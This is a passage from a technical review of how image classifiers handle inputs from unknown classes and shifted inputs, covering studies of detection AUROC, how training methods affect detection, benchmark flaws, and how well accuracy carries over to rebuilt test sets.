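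Holding out classes from the same source seems to make the task harder. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, trained networks on six of the ten kinds of animals and vehicles and tested them on the other four. The confidence rule had an average AUROC of 0.88, against 0.95 for scenes in the table. The two papers used different networks, so the choice of images may not explain the whole gap. With a thousand known ImageNet classes and a thousand unknown ones, the rule scored 0.79 on an easier set of unknown classes and 0.72 on a harder set.

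### Ordinary images that pass as familiar

In the experiment closest to the pizza problem, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs "truck", and its confidence on dogs covered almost the same range as its confidence on real trucks. The photographs clearly showed dogs, so mislabelled test images don't explain the result.

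Their network for airplanes, cats and trucks also had trouble with dogs, although it was about 95% accurate on its own three classes. They applied a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction. Its AUROC for separating dogs from images of those classes was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance level.

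Because three-class networks are toy models, Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet models, including some pretrained on far larger datasets. The unfamiliar images were from ImageNet categories outside the usual thousand, close-up photographs of textures, and nature photographs from iNaturalist. The confidence rule had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and three other rules based on the logits each averaged over 60%.

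An unfamiliar image can pass the threshold with only middling confidence, so the models were not necessarily nearly certain about the two-thirds that passed. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs has to be low enough to accept many that are difficult for the model. These include photographs to which several labels apply. Li and colleagues found that models were markedly less certain about such photographs than about other familiar ones.

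The models were more clearly overconfident on the "striped" category of the texture collection. Their confidence on these images was indistinguishable from their confidence on familiar photographs, and every logit-based rule did about as well as guessing. One model, a ResNet-50, was very confident on many of the striped images. People are unlikely to confuse a close-up of stripes with a photograph of an animal or a vehicle, so this failure doesn't fit the usual expectation that only near OOD images are hard to detect.

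Li and colleagues report similar failures in text, but these are weaker evidence about unknown classes. They tested BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. At the 95% setting, the logit-based rules accepted at least 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection drawn from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting those pairs may well have been correct. The paper gives inconsistent acceptance rates for QNLI, a collection drawn from a question-answering dataset: above 92% in the main text, but 83% to 88% in the appendix.

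### How much of the error a detector could remove

A detector might fail because it uses the network's features badly, or because the features don't contain the information it needs. Li and colleagues separated these causes with what they call an oracle. They collected features from four ImageNet models for familiar and unfamiliar images, trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on held-out images. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar images, so the oracle has a large advantage.

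Even with this advantage, the oracle could not clearly separate the groups on the more difficult collections. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, as error that no feature-based detector can remove. The same limit would apply to detectors that use confidence or logits, because the network computes both from the features.

The word "irreducible" is a little too strong. A linear oracle can only divide the features with a flat boundary, whereas distance-based detectors use curved ones. Features that a flat boundary can't separate might be separable in another way. The oracle's score is a good estimate of what the features contain, but it doesn't prove that no other method could do better.

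Much of the error came from using the features badly. The features vary in many directions, but only a few help identify a given kind of unfamiliar image. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to find the best directions, the distance detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, this removed nearly all of the error that the oracle had shown to be avoidable.

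An engineer can't easily make this improvement in practice, because the useful directions depend on which unfamiliar inputs the classifier receives. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for the extra ImageNet categories made the detector worse on textures and nature photographs.

### Confident labels from meaningless fragments

Networks can also label familiar photographs correctly for reasons largely unrelated to the object in them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest part of a photograph that a network needs to classify it. Their method repeatedly blanks out the pixel whose loss least reduces the network's confidence, until few remain. In photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, they kept 5%, or about 51 pixels.

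Three types of network, trained on whole photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, labelled these fragments almost as accurately as the originals. One type scored 94.8% on the fragments and 95.2% on the whole photographs. All three were slightly more confident on the fragments. Carter and colleagues also gave four people 100 fragments from photographs that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. On average, the people labelled 19.2% of the fragments correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and people get roughly 94% on whole photographs.

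On ImageNet, a network needed an average of only 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence. In an image of a giant panda, the pixels that were enough for the label included bamboo. In an image of a pizza, they lay mainly on the outline of the plate and the table behind it, and Carter and colleagues suggest that the network might therefore do poorly on other round things on tables.

When new networks were trained only on these fragments, they labelled other fragments with 92% to 95% accuracy, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns in the data. However, a network that had processed the whole photograph determined which pixels were kept. The positions of those pixels may partly indicate how that network classified the photograph, and the new networks could have learned to use this.

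A fragment of a cat photograph still has a correct label, so this experiment doesn't measure how networks respond to unknown classes. But it does show that a network can be highly confident when an image contains nothing a person would recognise as the object. An image from an unknown class might get the same label if it contained the right small pattern. These patterns seem fairly specific, though. Networks trained on whole photographs correctly classified only about 10% of randomly chosen fragments of the same size, and when fragments were chosen with one network, other networks correctly classified only 26% to 29% of them.

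### Why confidence usually falls

Dietterich and Guyer propose the familiarity hypothesis, that networks usually give lower scores to inputs from unknown classes because familiar features are missing. On this view, training produces features that respond to things like ears and fur. A photograph of a pizza activates fewer of them, so the largest logit is smaller, even though the network hasn't detected anything new in the photograph.

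In a network trained on six of ten classes of animals and vehicles, images from the six known classes had about 10 strongly active features (those with a value above 1), and images from the other four classes had about 6. This fits Vaze and colleagues' finding that images from unknown classes produce smaller feature values overall.

To check that the missing features belonged to the objects and not their backgrounds, Dietterich and Guyer trained another network on eight classes, including dogs, trains and boats. They blurred only the object in photographs of these classes and noted which features became less active. They then measured how much each feature lowered the largest logit in 857 images from seven unknown classes, such as cats and cars, compared with a typical familiar image. In the image with the lowest score, the loss of features that normally respond to the object and support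 the label accounted for 6.2 of the total drop of about 7.5. Across all 857 images, the same group of features explained nearly all the variation.

If a detector responds to missing features, as the hypothesis holds, it should also raise false alarms when familiar objects are hidden. Blurring the familiar objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, so a detector might well reject an image of a cat half hidden behind a sofa, as well as one of a pizza.

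Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's output tends towards a constant as the features weaken. This constant is close to the best answer the network could give if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training data, so a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs would tend towards 50% for each.

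Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by a set of weights, then adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues found that the features of training images tend to lie in the directions that the weights amplify most. The features of unfamiliar images line up less well with those directions, so the products are smaller, and this difference grows over successive layers. Near the end, the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues computed the output that the biases would produce with no signal from the image, and it was close to the constant answer.

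Confidence can fall on an unfamiliar input and still be high. Suppose a typical cat gives a logit difference of 4.6, which is a confidence of 99%, and the biases favour neither class. If a pizza activates the relevant features at 60% of their usual strength, roughly the ratio of 6 to 10 above, the difference is 2.76 and the confidence is still 94%. At a quarter of the usual strength the confidence is 76%, and it reaches 50% only when the signal disappears. The pizza is correctly ranked below the typical cat in every case, but a person who sees only "94% cat" has no sign that anything is wrong.

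The constant answer can be a confident one. If 90% of the training photographs showed dogs, a network whose output had drifted all the way to that answer would label the pizza "dog" with 90% confidence.

Kang and colleagues tested image and text networks on eight datasets. They measured how unfamiliar each set of test inputs was by how well a simple classifier could be trained to tell it from the training data. The networks' outputs generally came closer to the constant answer as the inputs became more unfamiliar. They also analysed this effect mathematically in simplified ReLU networks with inputs of limited size. Their analysis doesn't conflict with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, in which confidence approaches 100%, because that theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit.

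All of these experiments used changed inputs for which one of the known answers was still correct, such as noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by different customers. They therefore don't show directly that the output drifts towards a constant for inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as pizzas. Such a drift is plausible, because studies both by Dietterich and Guyer and by Vaze and colleagues provide evidence that features weaken on unknown classes.

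### Which features an unfamiliar image happens to contain

The two sets of results are consistent if confidence depends on whether an image contains features that separate the known classes. An image with few of these features produces a weak signal, and the output moves towards the constant answer. If an image has strong features of one class, the classifier can label it confidently, whatever else the image shows.

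The exceptions that Kang and colleagues found support this explanation. They altered images of digits to make a network misread them. By their measure, the altered digits were less familiar than the originals, but they produced larger features in every layer and outputs further from the constant answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the alterations pushed the features into the directions that the weights respond to. The evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues are probably similar, since the search kept whatever raised a class's score.

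Kang and colleagues found another exception without trying to fool the network. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards its constant answer when the faces were blurry, but speckled noise moved its estimates away from the constant, towards older ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, and that the speckles had the same effect.

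Stripes may work in much the same way. ImageNet's classes include zebras and tigers, and a feature that responds to stripes would help separate them from other animals. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't trace the confident answers to particular features.

Dietterich and Guyer's measurements give more direct support. In the unfamiliar images with the highest scores, the features that respond to familiar objects were more active than in a typical image of the class the network chose. The strength of those features also correlated closely with how well these images could be told apart from familiar ones.

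An image often has such features because it resembles a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of networks to confuse very similar new classes with known ones at high confidence. But human judgments of similarity don't reliably predict which images will have these features. Dogs don't look like trucks, yet some of the features that separated trucks from cars evidently responded to dogs.

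This makes the explanation better at accounting for errors than at predicting them. An engineer who knows only that a classifier separates cats from dogs can't tell which of its features a pizza will activate. Testing it on pizzas would show which ones, but the result might not hold for bicycles.

A detector based on a classifier's scores can also miss an unfamiliar object that appears beside a familiar one. Dietterich and Guyer point out that the familiar object will still activate all the usual features. If a classifier were trained on cats but not pizzas, a photograph of a cat next to a pizza would correctly get a high score for "cat", and the detector would not reject it. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

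## Whether more accurate classifiers are better at spotting unknown classes

High accuracy on cats and dogs can't guarantee that a classifier will handle pizzas sensibly, because two classifiers with the same accuracy can treat pizzas in opposite ways. But test accuracy could still help someone choose between two classifiers if the networks engineers train get better at spotting unknown classes as they get better at their tasks.

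Researchers test this by measuring the task accuracy of many trained classifiers and their AUROC on images from unknown classes, then computing the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means they rise together, −1 means one falls as the other rises, and 0 means there is no such trend. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line. A rank (Spearman) correlation uses only the order of the classifiers on each measure.

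### The optimistic result

The optimistic view comes mainly from Vaze and colleagues, in a paper subtitled "A good closed-set classifier is all you need?" They trained small networks on standard image collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, and photographs of animals and vehicles, and held out some classes in each collection as unknown. Across several collections and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones had a Pearson correlation of 0.95.

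Part of that figure probably reflects differences between the collections. Digits are easy to classify, and unfamiliar digits are easy to detect. In earlier papers, the plain confidence rule had an AUROC of 0.978 on digits but only 0.577 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 kinds of object. A correlation across such different collections could be high even if the more accurate networks were no better at detection within each collection.

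This objection doesn't apply to Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, in which every network had the same thousand known classes. They tested networks of several designs on classes from a larger version of ImageNet. They used ImageNet's own tree of categories to pick a thousand "hard" unknown classes close to the known ones and a thousand "easy" ones further away. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and success at spotting unknown ones was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among networks in the ResNet family alone, it was 0.99 for the hard classes and 1.00 for the easy ones.

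They also tried to improve detection of unknown classes by improving accuracy. They trained a small network for longer, with more varied alterations of the training images and softened labels, and both accuracy and detection improved. On Tiny ImageNet, the confidence rule's AUROC rose from the earlier 0.577 to 0.827. This is better evidence than a correlation because it comes from deliberately changing the training. But the starting AUROC was little better than guessing, so there was plenty of room to improve.

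Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if it correctly labels a fraction p of the images to which it gives confidence p. With unlimited data, the network that minimizes the usual training loss is perfectly calibrated. More accurate networks may be closer to that ideal, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of a problem, such as an image from an unknown class.

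The last step of this argument is the weak one, because calibration concerns familiar images. If a classifier is right on 94% of the pets it labels with 94% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level whatever confidence it gives to pizzas. The example for Chow's rule showed that even a classifier with exact probabilities can be confident about an image that resembles neither pet. Whether calibration helps in practice therefore has to be measured.

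### A comparison of 525 public classifiers

A much larger comparison also found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at spotting unknown classes, though the relation was looser. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers with the plain confidence rule. For each classifier, they ranked the unknown classes by its average confidence on them. They then picked eleven groups of a thousand classes each, from the easiest for that classifier (lowest confidence) to the hardest (highest confidence), and tested it on new images from each group.

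The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the difficulty level. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations tend to weaken when the range of accuracies narrows. Still, an engineer today is more likely to choose among good classifiers than between a good one and a bad one.

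Another measure better predicted detection of unknown classes within that top fifth. Galil and colleagues calculated how well each classifier's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images. The rank correlation between this measure and detection of unknown classes was between 0.54 and 0.77. An engineer can compute the measure without collecting unfamiliar images.

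Some of the overall correlation may arise because classifiers had already seen the unknown classes in training. Many public ImageNet classifiers first train on the larger version of ImageNet, the source of the unknown classes. Galil and colleagues found that this extra training improved detection, and it often improves accuracy too. Vaze and colleagues raised the same problem for a vision transformer that didn't fit their trend, since its earlier training had included some of the "unknown" classes.

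A classifier can also rank above others and still be poor at detecting unknown classes. On the hardest group of unknown classes, all the classifiers performed close to chance. Each labelled more than half the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that viceroys closely resemble. Viceroys were unusual in being hard for nearly every classifier. Most unknown classes fell into every difficulty level, depending on the classifier, so a class that one classifier rejects easily may be among the hardest for another.

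### One network design, trained in 56 ways

Both of these studies compared networks that differed in design, size and training at once. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) kept the design fixed and tested 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. All were trained only on ImageNet, and none were tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs, but their training methods differed. Some versions were trained on altered or blended photographs, some were first trained without labels, and others were trained with elaborate procedures meant to maximize accuracy. Fifteen had adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the network misclassify them and usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

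Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors to every network. Their eight sets of unfamiliar images covered near and far OOD, simple images such as handwritten digits, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a failing sensor. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of the standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38), and got slightly worse as accuracy rose further (−0.082). Across all the networks, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.04. The same rise and fall appeared in all four groups of unfamiliar images.

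The table lists some of the networks from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*. AUROC and FPR@95 are averages over all the detectors and test sets. Calibration error is the typical gap between a network's confidence and the share of familiar images it classifies correctly at that confidence.

| Training method | Task accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 13.3% | 0.706 | 73% |
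| Only photographs repainted in artistic styles | 60.2% | 6.8% | 0.847 | 47% |
| Standard | 76.2% | 3.6% | 0.891 | 42% |
| AugMix (mixtures of altered copies of each photograph) | 77.6% | 1.9% | 0.897 | 41% |
| MixUp (blends of two photographs) | 77.6% | 20.4% | 0.841 | 53% |
| CutMix (patches of one photograph pasted into another) | 78.6% | 18.8% | 0.797 | 59% |
| timm D (a high-accuracy recipe) | 80.0% | 3.0% | 0.835 | 57% |
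| TorchVision 2 (a high-accuracy recipe) | 80.9% | 41.3% | 0.743 | 63% |

The most accurate of the 56 networks, TorchVision 2, was among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. It did worse than the network trained on repainted photographs, which classifies only 60% of familiar images correctly. AugMix and MixUp produced networks with nearly the same accuracy, but the AugMix network was clearly better at detecting unfamiliar images.

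The −0.082 figure makes the fall look smaller than it was. Krumpl and colleagues computed it over every combination of network, detector and kind of unfamiliar image, so the large differences between detectors and test sets hide the differences between networks. Averaged over detectors and test sets, AUROC is lower than the standard network's for 24 of the 26 networks that are more accurate than it. Among those 26, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is −0.54.

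The rise is also less informative than it looks, because it comes mostly from the adversarially trained networks, whose accuracy and detection both decline as that training gets stronger. For those networks alone the correlation is again 0.38, while the supplement reports no significant correlation within any of the other large groups. Accuracy therefore seems to matter less for detection than the kind of training.

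Calibration does not explain detection performance well either. Calibration error had a rank correlation of only −0.17 with AUROC, and this too came mostly from the adversarially trained networks. The timm D network is a counterexample, since it is more accurate and slightly better calibrated than the standard network but worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

### How a training method can raise accuracy and harm detection

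In ordinary training, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows, but several of the newer methods put a limit on this. With label smoothing, the target for a photograph of a cat might be 95% "cat" and 5% "dog" instead of 100% and 0%. The loss is then lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 2.94, and it rises if the gap widens further. MixUp has a similar effect, because an image blended from 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 70% "cat" and 30% "dog".

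These methods can make a network more accurate by limiting how closely it fits its training photographs. But many detectors rely on familiar images producing larger features and logits than unfamiliar ones. If training holds down the values for familiar images, they overlap more with the values for unfamiliar ones.

Krumpl and colleagues found this compression in the networks themselves. Compared with TorchVision 2, whose training recipe combines MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing, the standard network had features 2.9 times as large on average, with 4.2 times the total variance. When they used the largest logit to detect iNaturalist's nature photographs, the FPR@95 was 31% with the standard network, 58% with MixUp, 71% with CutMix and 78% with TorchVision 2. Detectors that measure distances between features, or statistical patterns among them, degraded less.

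*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports a similar result for a smaller network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Wang, Vaze and Han found that MixUp raised the network's accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered the largest-logit detector's average AUROC on six collections of unfamiliar images from 0.944 to 0.866. On tests that used held-out classes from the same or similar collections, the average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.903 to 0.907. The harm a training method does can therefore depend on which unfamiliar images researchers test.

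### Why earlier studies missed the fall

Krumpl and colleagues argue that earlier studies confused the effects of training with those of design and size. A larger network can be better both at its task and at detecting unknown classes. If researchers compare small and large ResNets with similar training, accuracy and detection will rise together, which would explain the nearly perfect correlations that Vaze and colleagues found within that family. The two results are compatible because making a network larger may well improve detection, while a new training recipe that makes the same network more accurate may worsen detection.

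The earlier studies also relied mostly on confidence or a few other simple detectors, and confidence is inherently linked to accuracy. Networks tend to be less confident about familiar images they misclassify, so those images are harder to tell from unfamiliar ones. On average over the 56 networks, the confidence rule had an AUROC of 0.907 when Krumpl and colleagues counted only correctly classified familiar images, and 0.677 when they counted only misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by accuracy. Raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would therefore produce a small gain, from 0.852 to 0.863, even if the network responded to unfamiliar images exactly as before.

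Wang, Vaze and Han, two of whom had worked on the optimistic paper, also reported a reversal in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They state that accuracy and detection are positively related on small datasets but inversely related on large ones. They support this with only a brief remark, and Krumpl and colleagues point out that the comparison covered a narrow set of models. The claim agrees with the part of the ResNet-50 results where detection worsens as accuracy rises, but it is weak additional evidence.

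ResNet-50 is only one design. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained on the same data and found them more accurate but no better at detection. Four networks are too few to show whether transformers follow the same rise and fall.

### Models that adapt during use

The conflict can be sharper when a classifier keeps learning after deployment. Test-time adaptation adjusts a network using the unlabelled images it receives, for example to help it cope with fog or a noisy camera. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, examined what happens when some of those images belong to unknown classes. They gave a network corrupted photographs, half showing the ten kinds of animals and vehicles it knew and half showing house numbers.

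Without adaptation, the network was 81.7% accurate on the known classes and had an AUROC of 0.779 for detecting the house numbers. All eight adaptation methods improved accuracy, but the more accurate methods tended to have lower AUROCs, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between the two measures. SoTTA had the highest accuracy (86.3%) and the lowest AUROC (0.681), while UniEnt+ had the lowest accuracy of the eight (84.5%) and the highest AUROC (0.874).

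The reason may be how these methods change the network's confidence. Tent, the simplest, adjusts the network to make more confident predictions. This helps with blurry cats, but it also makes the network more confident about house numbers, and Tent's AUROC was only 0.700. UniEnt+ tries to identify the unfamiliar images and makes the network less confident about them.

The pattern was weaker when Li and Shelhamer replaced the house numbers with photographs of other objects, with a correlation of −0.71 and AUROCs all between 0.770 and 0.818. In their main ImageNet tests, most methods detected unknown classes no better than chance, so there is little to learn from ranking them. A vision transformer did better than ResNet-50 on both accuracy and detection in these tests, another case where changing the design moved the two in the same direction.

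### Whether the benchmarks measure novelty

All these correlations depend on the test images containing no objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, 2023) inspected popular test sets for ImageNet classifiers and found that many supposedly unfamiliar images did contain such objects. In some sets, more than half did. They built a replacement called NINCO and checked every image in it by hand.

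Familiar objects hidden in supposedly unfamiliar test images make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on truly unfamiliar images, but 20% of the supposedly unfamiliar images contain known objects, and it ranks these no differently from other familiar images. Its measured AUROC is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.86. This error can penalize accurate classifiers more, because a better classifier is more likely to recognise a cat in the corner of a "non-cat" photograph, and the benchmark counts its justified confidence as a mistake.

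This could create a spurious negative correlation, but it probably doesn't explain the ResNet-50 results. The fall also appeared with the synthetic images, which contain no hidden cats, and NINCO was one of the two near OOD sets.

Removing known objects from a set of unknown classes requires many decisions. Galil and colleagues took their unknown classes from the larger ImageNet, which has a class "bear" as well as the known class "brown bear", and lists "hen" twice under different codes. They removed such classes, along with classes whose objects usually appear with known ones, such as pool tables, which appear with pool balls. They kept viceroy butterflies because an expert can tell them from monarchs, but let other researchers leave them out.

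Choosing test images using a particular network can also bias the results. ImageNet-O, a popular set of difficult images, contains pictures that ResNet-50 had trouble detecting as unknown. Galil and colleagues found that all their other classifiers did better on it than ResNet-50. A poor score on ImageNet-O can therefore reflect how researchers selected the images as much as any general weakness in the classifier.

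Even when an image belongs to an unknown class, a network may detect it for the wrong reason. In one standard test, a network learns four classes, such as airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and then has to reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies from another image collection. Vaze and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the network responds to the new kinds of object or to low-level differences between the photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built the ImageNet-OOD test set to reduce such differences. They found that detectors responded more to changes in appearance than to new classes, and that newer detectors had little advantage over the plain confidence rule when only the class was new.

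The problem is worse for detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained a simple linear detector on the features of ImageNet networks, using half of one unfamiliar collection, and tested it on the other half. Its average AUROC was 0.989. When they trained it on the other unfamiliar collections instead, so that the test collection was new to it, the AUROC fell to 0.917. For networks trained on a hundred classes of small photographs, the same change lowered it from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a rule that had learned from no unfamiliar images. Most of the detector's apparent gain had come from recognising the collection it was trained on.

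To find out what such a detector learns, Lee and Kang gave it the distances from each image to all the known classes. In one version, they kept the distances in a fixed class order, so the detector could learn that a certain collection of images tends to lie near, say, the spaniels. In the other, they sorted the distances by size, which hid the class each one belonged to. For the ImageNet networks, the gap between the two ways of testing was 8.3 percentage points of AUROC with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted distances. For the smaller photographs, it was 16.8 and 6.8.

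This casts some doubt on the "oracle" that Li, Lu and colleagues used to estimate how much of a detector's error is avoidable, since they trained it on images from the same unfamiliar collections that they tested it on. The oracle may have relied partly on information that identified the collection, which a detector for unforeseen inputs couldn't use.

The correlations between accuracy and detection are less exposed to this problem. The confidence rule that Galil and colleagues used does not learn from unfamiliar images. The detectors in the ResNet-50 study have at most two or three settings, which are chosen on a separate validation set, and Lee and Kang found no inflation when they chose a single setting this way.

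### What a correlation means for someone with one classifier

A correlation across many classifiers is most useful for choosing between them. If accuracy and AUROC roughly follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, a rank correlation of 0.65 means that the more accurate of two randomly chosen classifiers is also the better detector about 73% of the time. For two classifiers from the most accurate fifth in the study by Galil and colleagues, the chance is only about 62% to 65%. With no other information, it is still reasonable to choose the more accurate one.

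How two classifiers differ can change which one is likely to be better at spotting unknown classes. If one is a larger network with the same training, its higher accuracy is a fairly good sign that it is better. If they have the same design and one is more accurate because of MixUp or label smoothing, the ResNet-50 results suggest that the less accurate one is better, at least for detectors that use confidence or logits.

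Someone who already has a classifier can't tell from its accuracy alone how well it will detect unfamiliar images, because a correlation doesn't give the level of performance. The standard ResNet-50 wrongly accepted an average of 42% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, with a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points across detectors and test sets. Over Krumpl and colleagues' whole experiment, the choice of network alone accounted for about 10% of the variation in AUROC, the kind of unfamiliar image for 34%, and the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%.

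It is uncertain whether a more accurate dog-or-cat classifier would be better or worse at spotting unknown classes. The networks in these studies had between four and a thousand known classes. A two-class network can succeed with fewer distinctions between objects, and at 99% accuracy there is almost no room for the differences in accuracy that these correlations rely on. Its owner would learn more from giving it a few hundred photographs of food, furniture and other animals, and counting how many it accepts as dogs or cats, than from its accuracy.

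## Whether accuracy carries over when the classes stay the same but the inputs change

A dog-or-cat classifier can correctly label a cat photographed at night, but it has no correct label for a pizza. The features that separate cats from dogs in daylight may still work in the dark. Task accuracy is therefore more likely to be evidence of good behaviour on changed inputs than on unknown classes, and some large experiments support this.

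### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how well accuracy carries over when almost nothing changes. They built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the steps used to build the original. They took images from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, that were uploaded around the same time as the original images, and hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to select valid images under the original instructions. Then they ran existing classifiers on both sets.

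Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, typically by 10 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The 95% confidence interval for its original score was 82.5% to 83.2%, but such an interval covers only new images from the same distribution. Recht and colleagues had tried hard to keep the distribution the same, yet a slight change was enough to make the interval useless for predicting accuracy on the new photographs.

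The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, however. A classifier's new accuracy was close to a linear function of its old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3% on the original set. The formula gives 66.7% for the new set, and the network scored 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were a little harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. Sampling error can't explain the drop, since with 10,000 photographs it is only about one percentage point. If researchers had inflated the original scores by adjusting classifiers for years to do well on that test set, the most recent classifiers would have lost the most accuracy on the new photographs, but they generally lost slightly less than older ones.

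Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and classifiers' accuracy fell again. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) notes that people do about equally well on the old and new versions, so the new images may be harder only for classifiers.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found the same pattern under much larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and tested them on changes such as added fog, satellite images from later years and wildlife cameras in new places. For many of these changes, a model's accuracy in the old setting closely predicted its accuracy in the new one, which they called "accuracy on the line".

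A straight line through raw accuracies can't hold everywhere, because accuracy has to stay between 0% and 100%. The ImageNet formula gives a negative score to any classifier below about 18%. Miller and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The fitted line is then

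probit(new accuracy) = a × probit(original accuracy) + b

To predict a classifier's accuracy in a new setting, an engineer tests several other classifiers in both settings, converts their scores, and fits a and b to them. The engineer then puts the first classifier's original accuracy into the formula and converts the result back to a percentage.

The scores from Recht and colleagues show how well this can work. A probit line through just two of their classifiers, ResNet-152 and AlexNet, has a = 0.955 and b = −0.307. The table compares its predictions with those of the straight line they fitted to all the classifiers.

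| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Straight-line prediction | Probit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | (used for the fit) |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | (used for the fit) |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% |

Researchers measure the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.996 for 219 ImageNet classifiers on the rebuilt test set, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 classifiers in fog, and 0.984 for the satellite images. Training a network for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved it along the same line. On this evidence, an engineer who improves a classifier's accuracy on its task can expect its accuracy in the new setting to improve too.

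Fitting the line requires labelled inputs from the new setting, but an engineer who has a few thousand labelled night-time photographs can test the classifier on them directly. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, mention a partial solution from other researchers, who have found that the rate at which networks agree with each other can follow a similar line. Measuring agreement needs no labels.

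### Why a line might appear, and where it doesn't

Classical bounds like the one by Ben-David and colleagues don't predict such a line, because they allow almost anything when the distributions differ a lot. Mania and Sra, whose work Miller and colleagues discuss, proposed a condition that does imply a roughly straight line, which is that the chances of certain combinations of errors by several models change little in the new setting. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of their own in which a line appears. Each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud of points with spread σ, and the clouds are centred at μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ labels a point by the sign of θ·x, so

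probit(original accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now suppose the change multiplies μ by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and also moves the centres a distance β in opposite random directions, Δ and −Δ. Then

probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(original accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to θ, so the last term is near zero. Every linear classifier then falls close to the same line, with slope α/γ. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops to about 91.9%.

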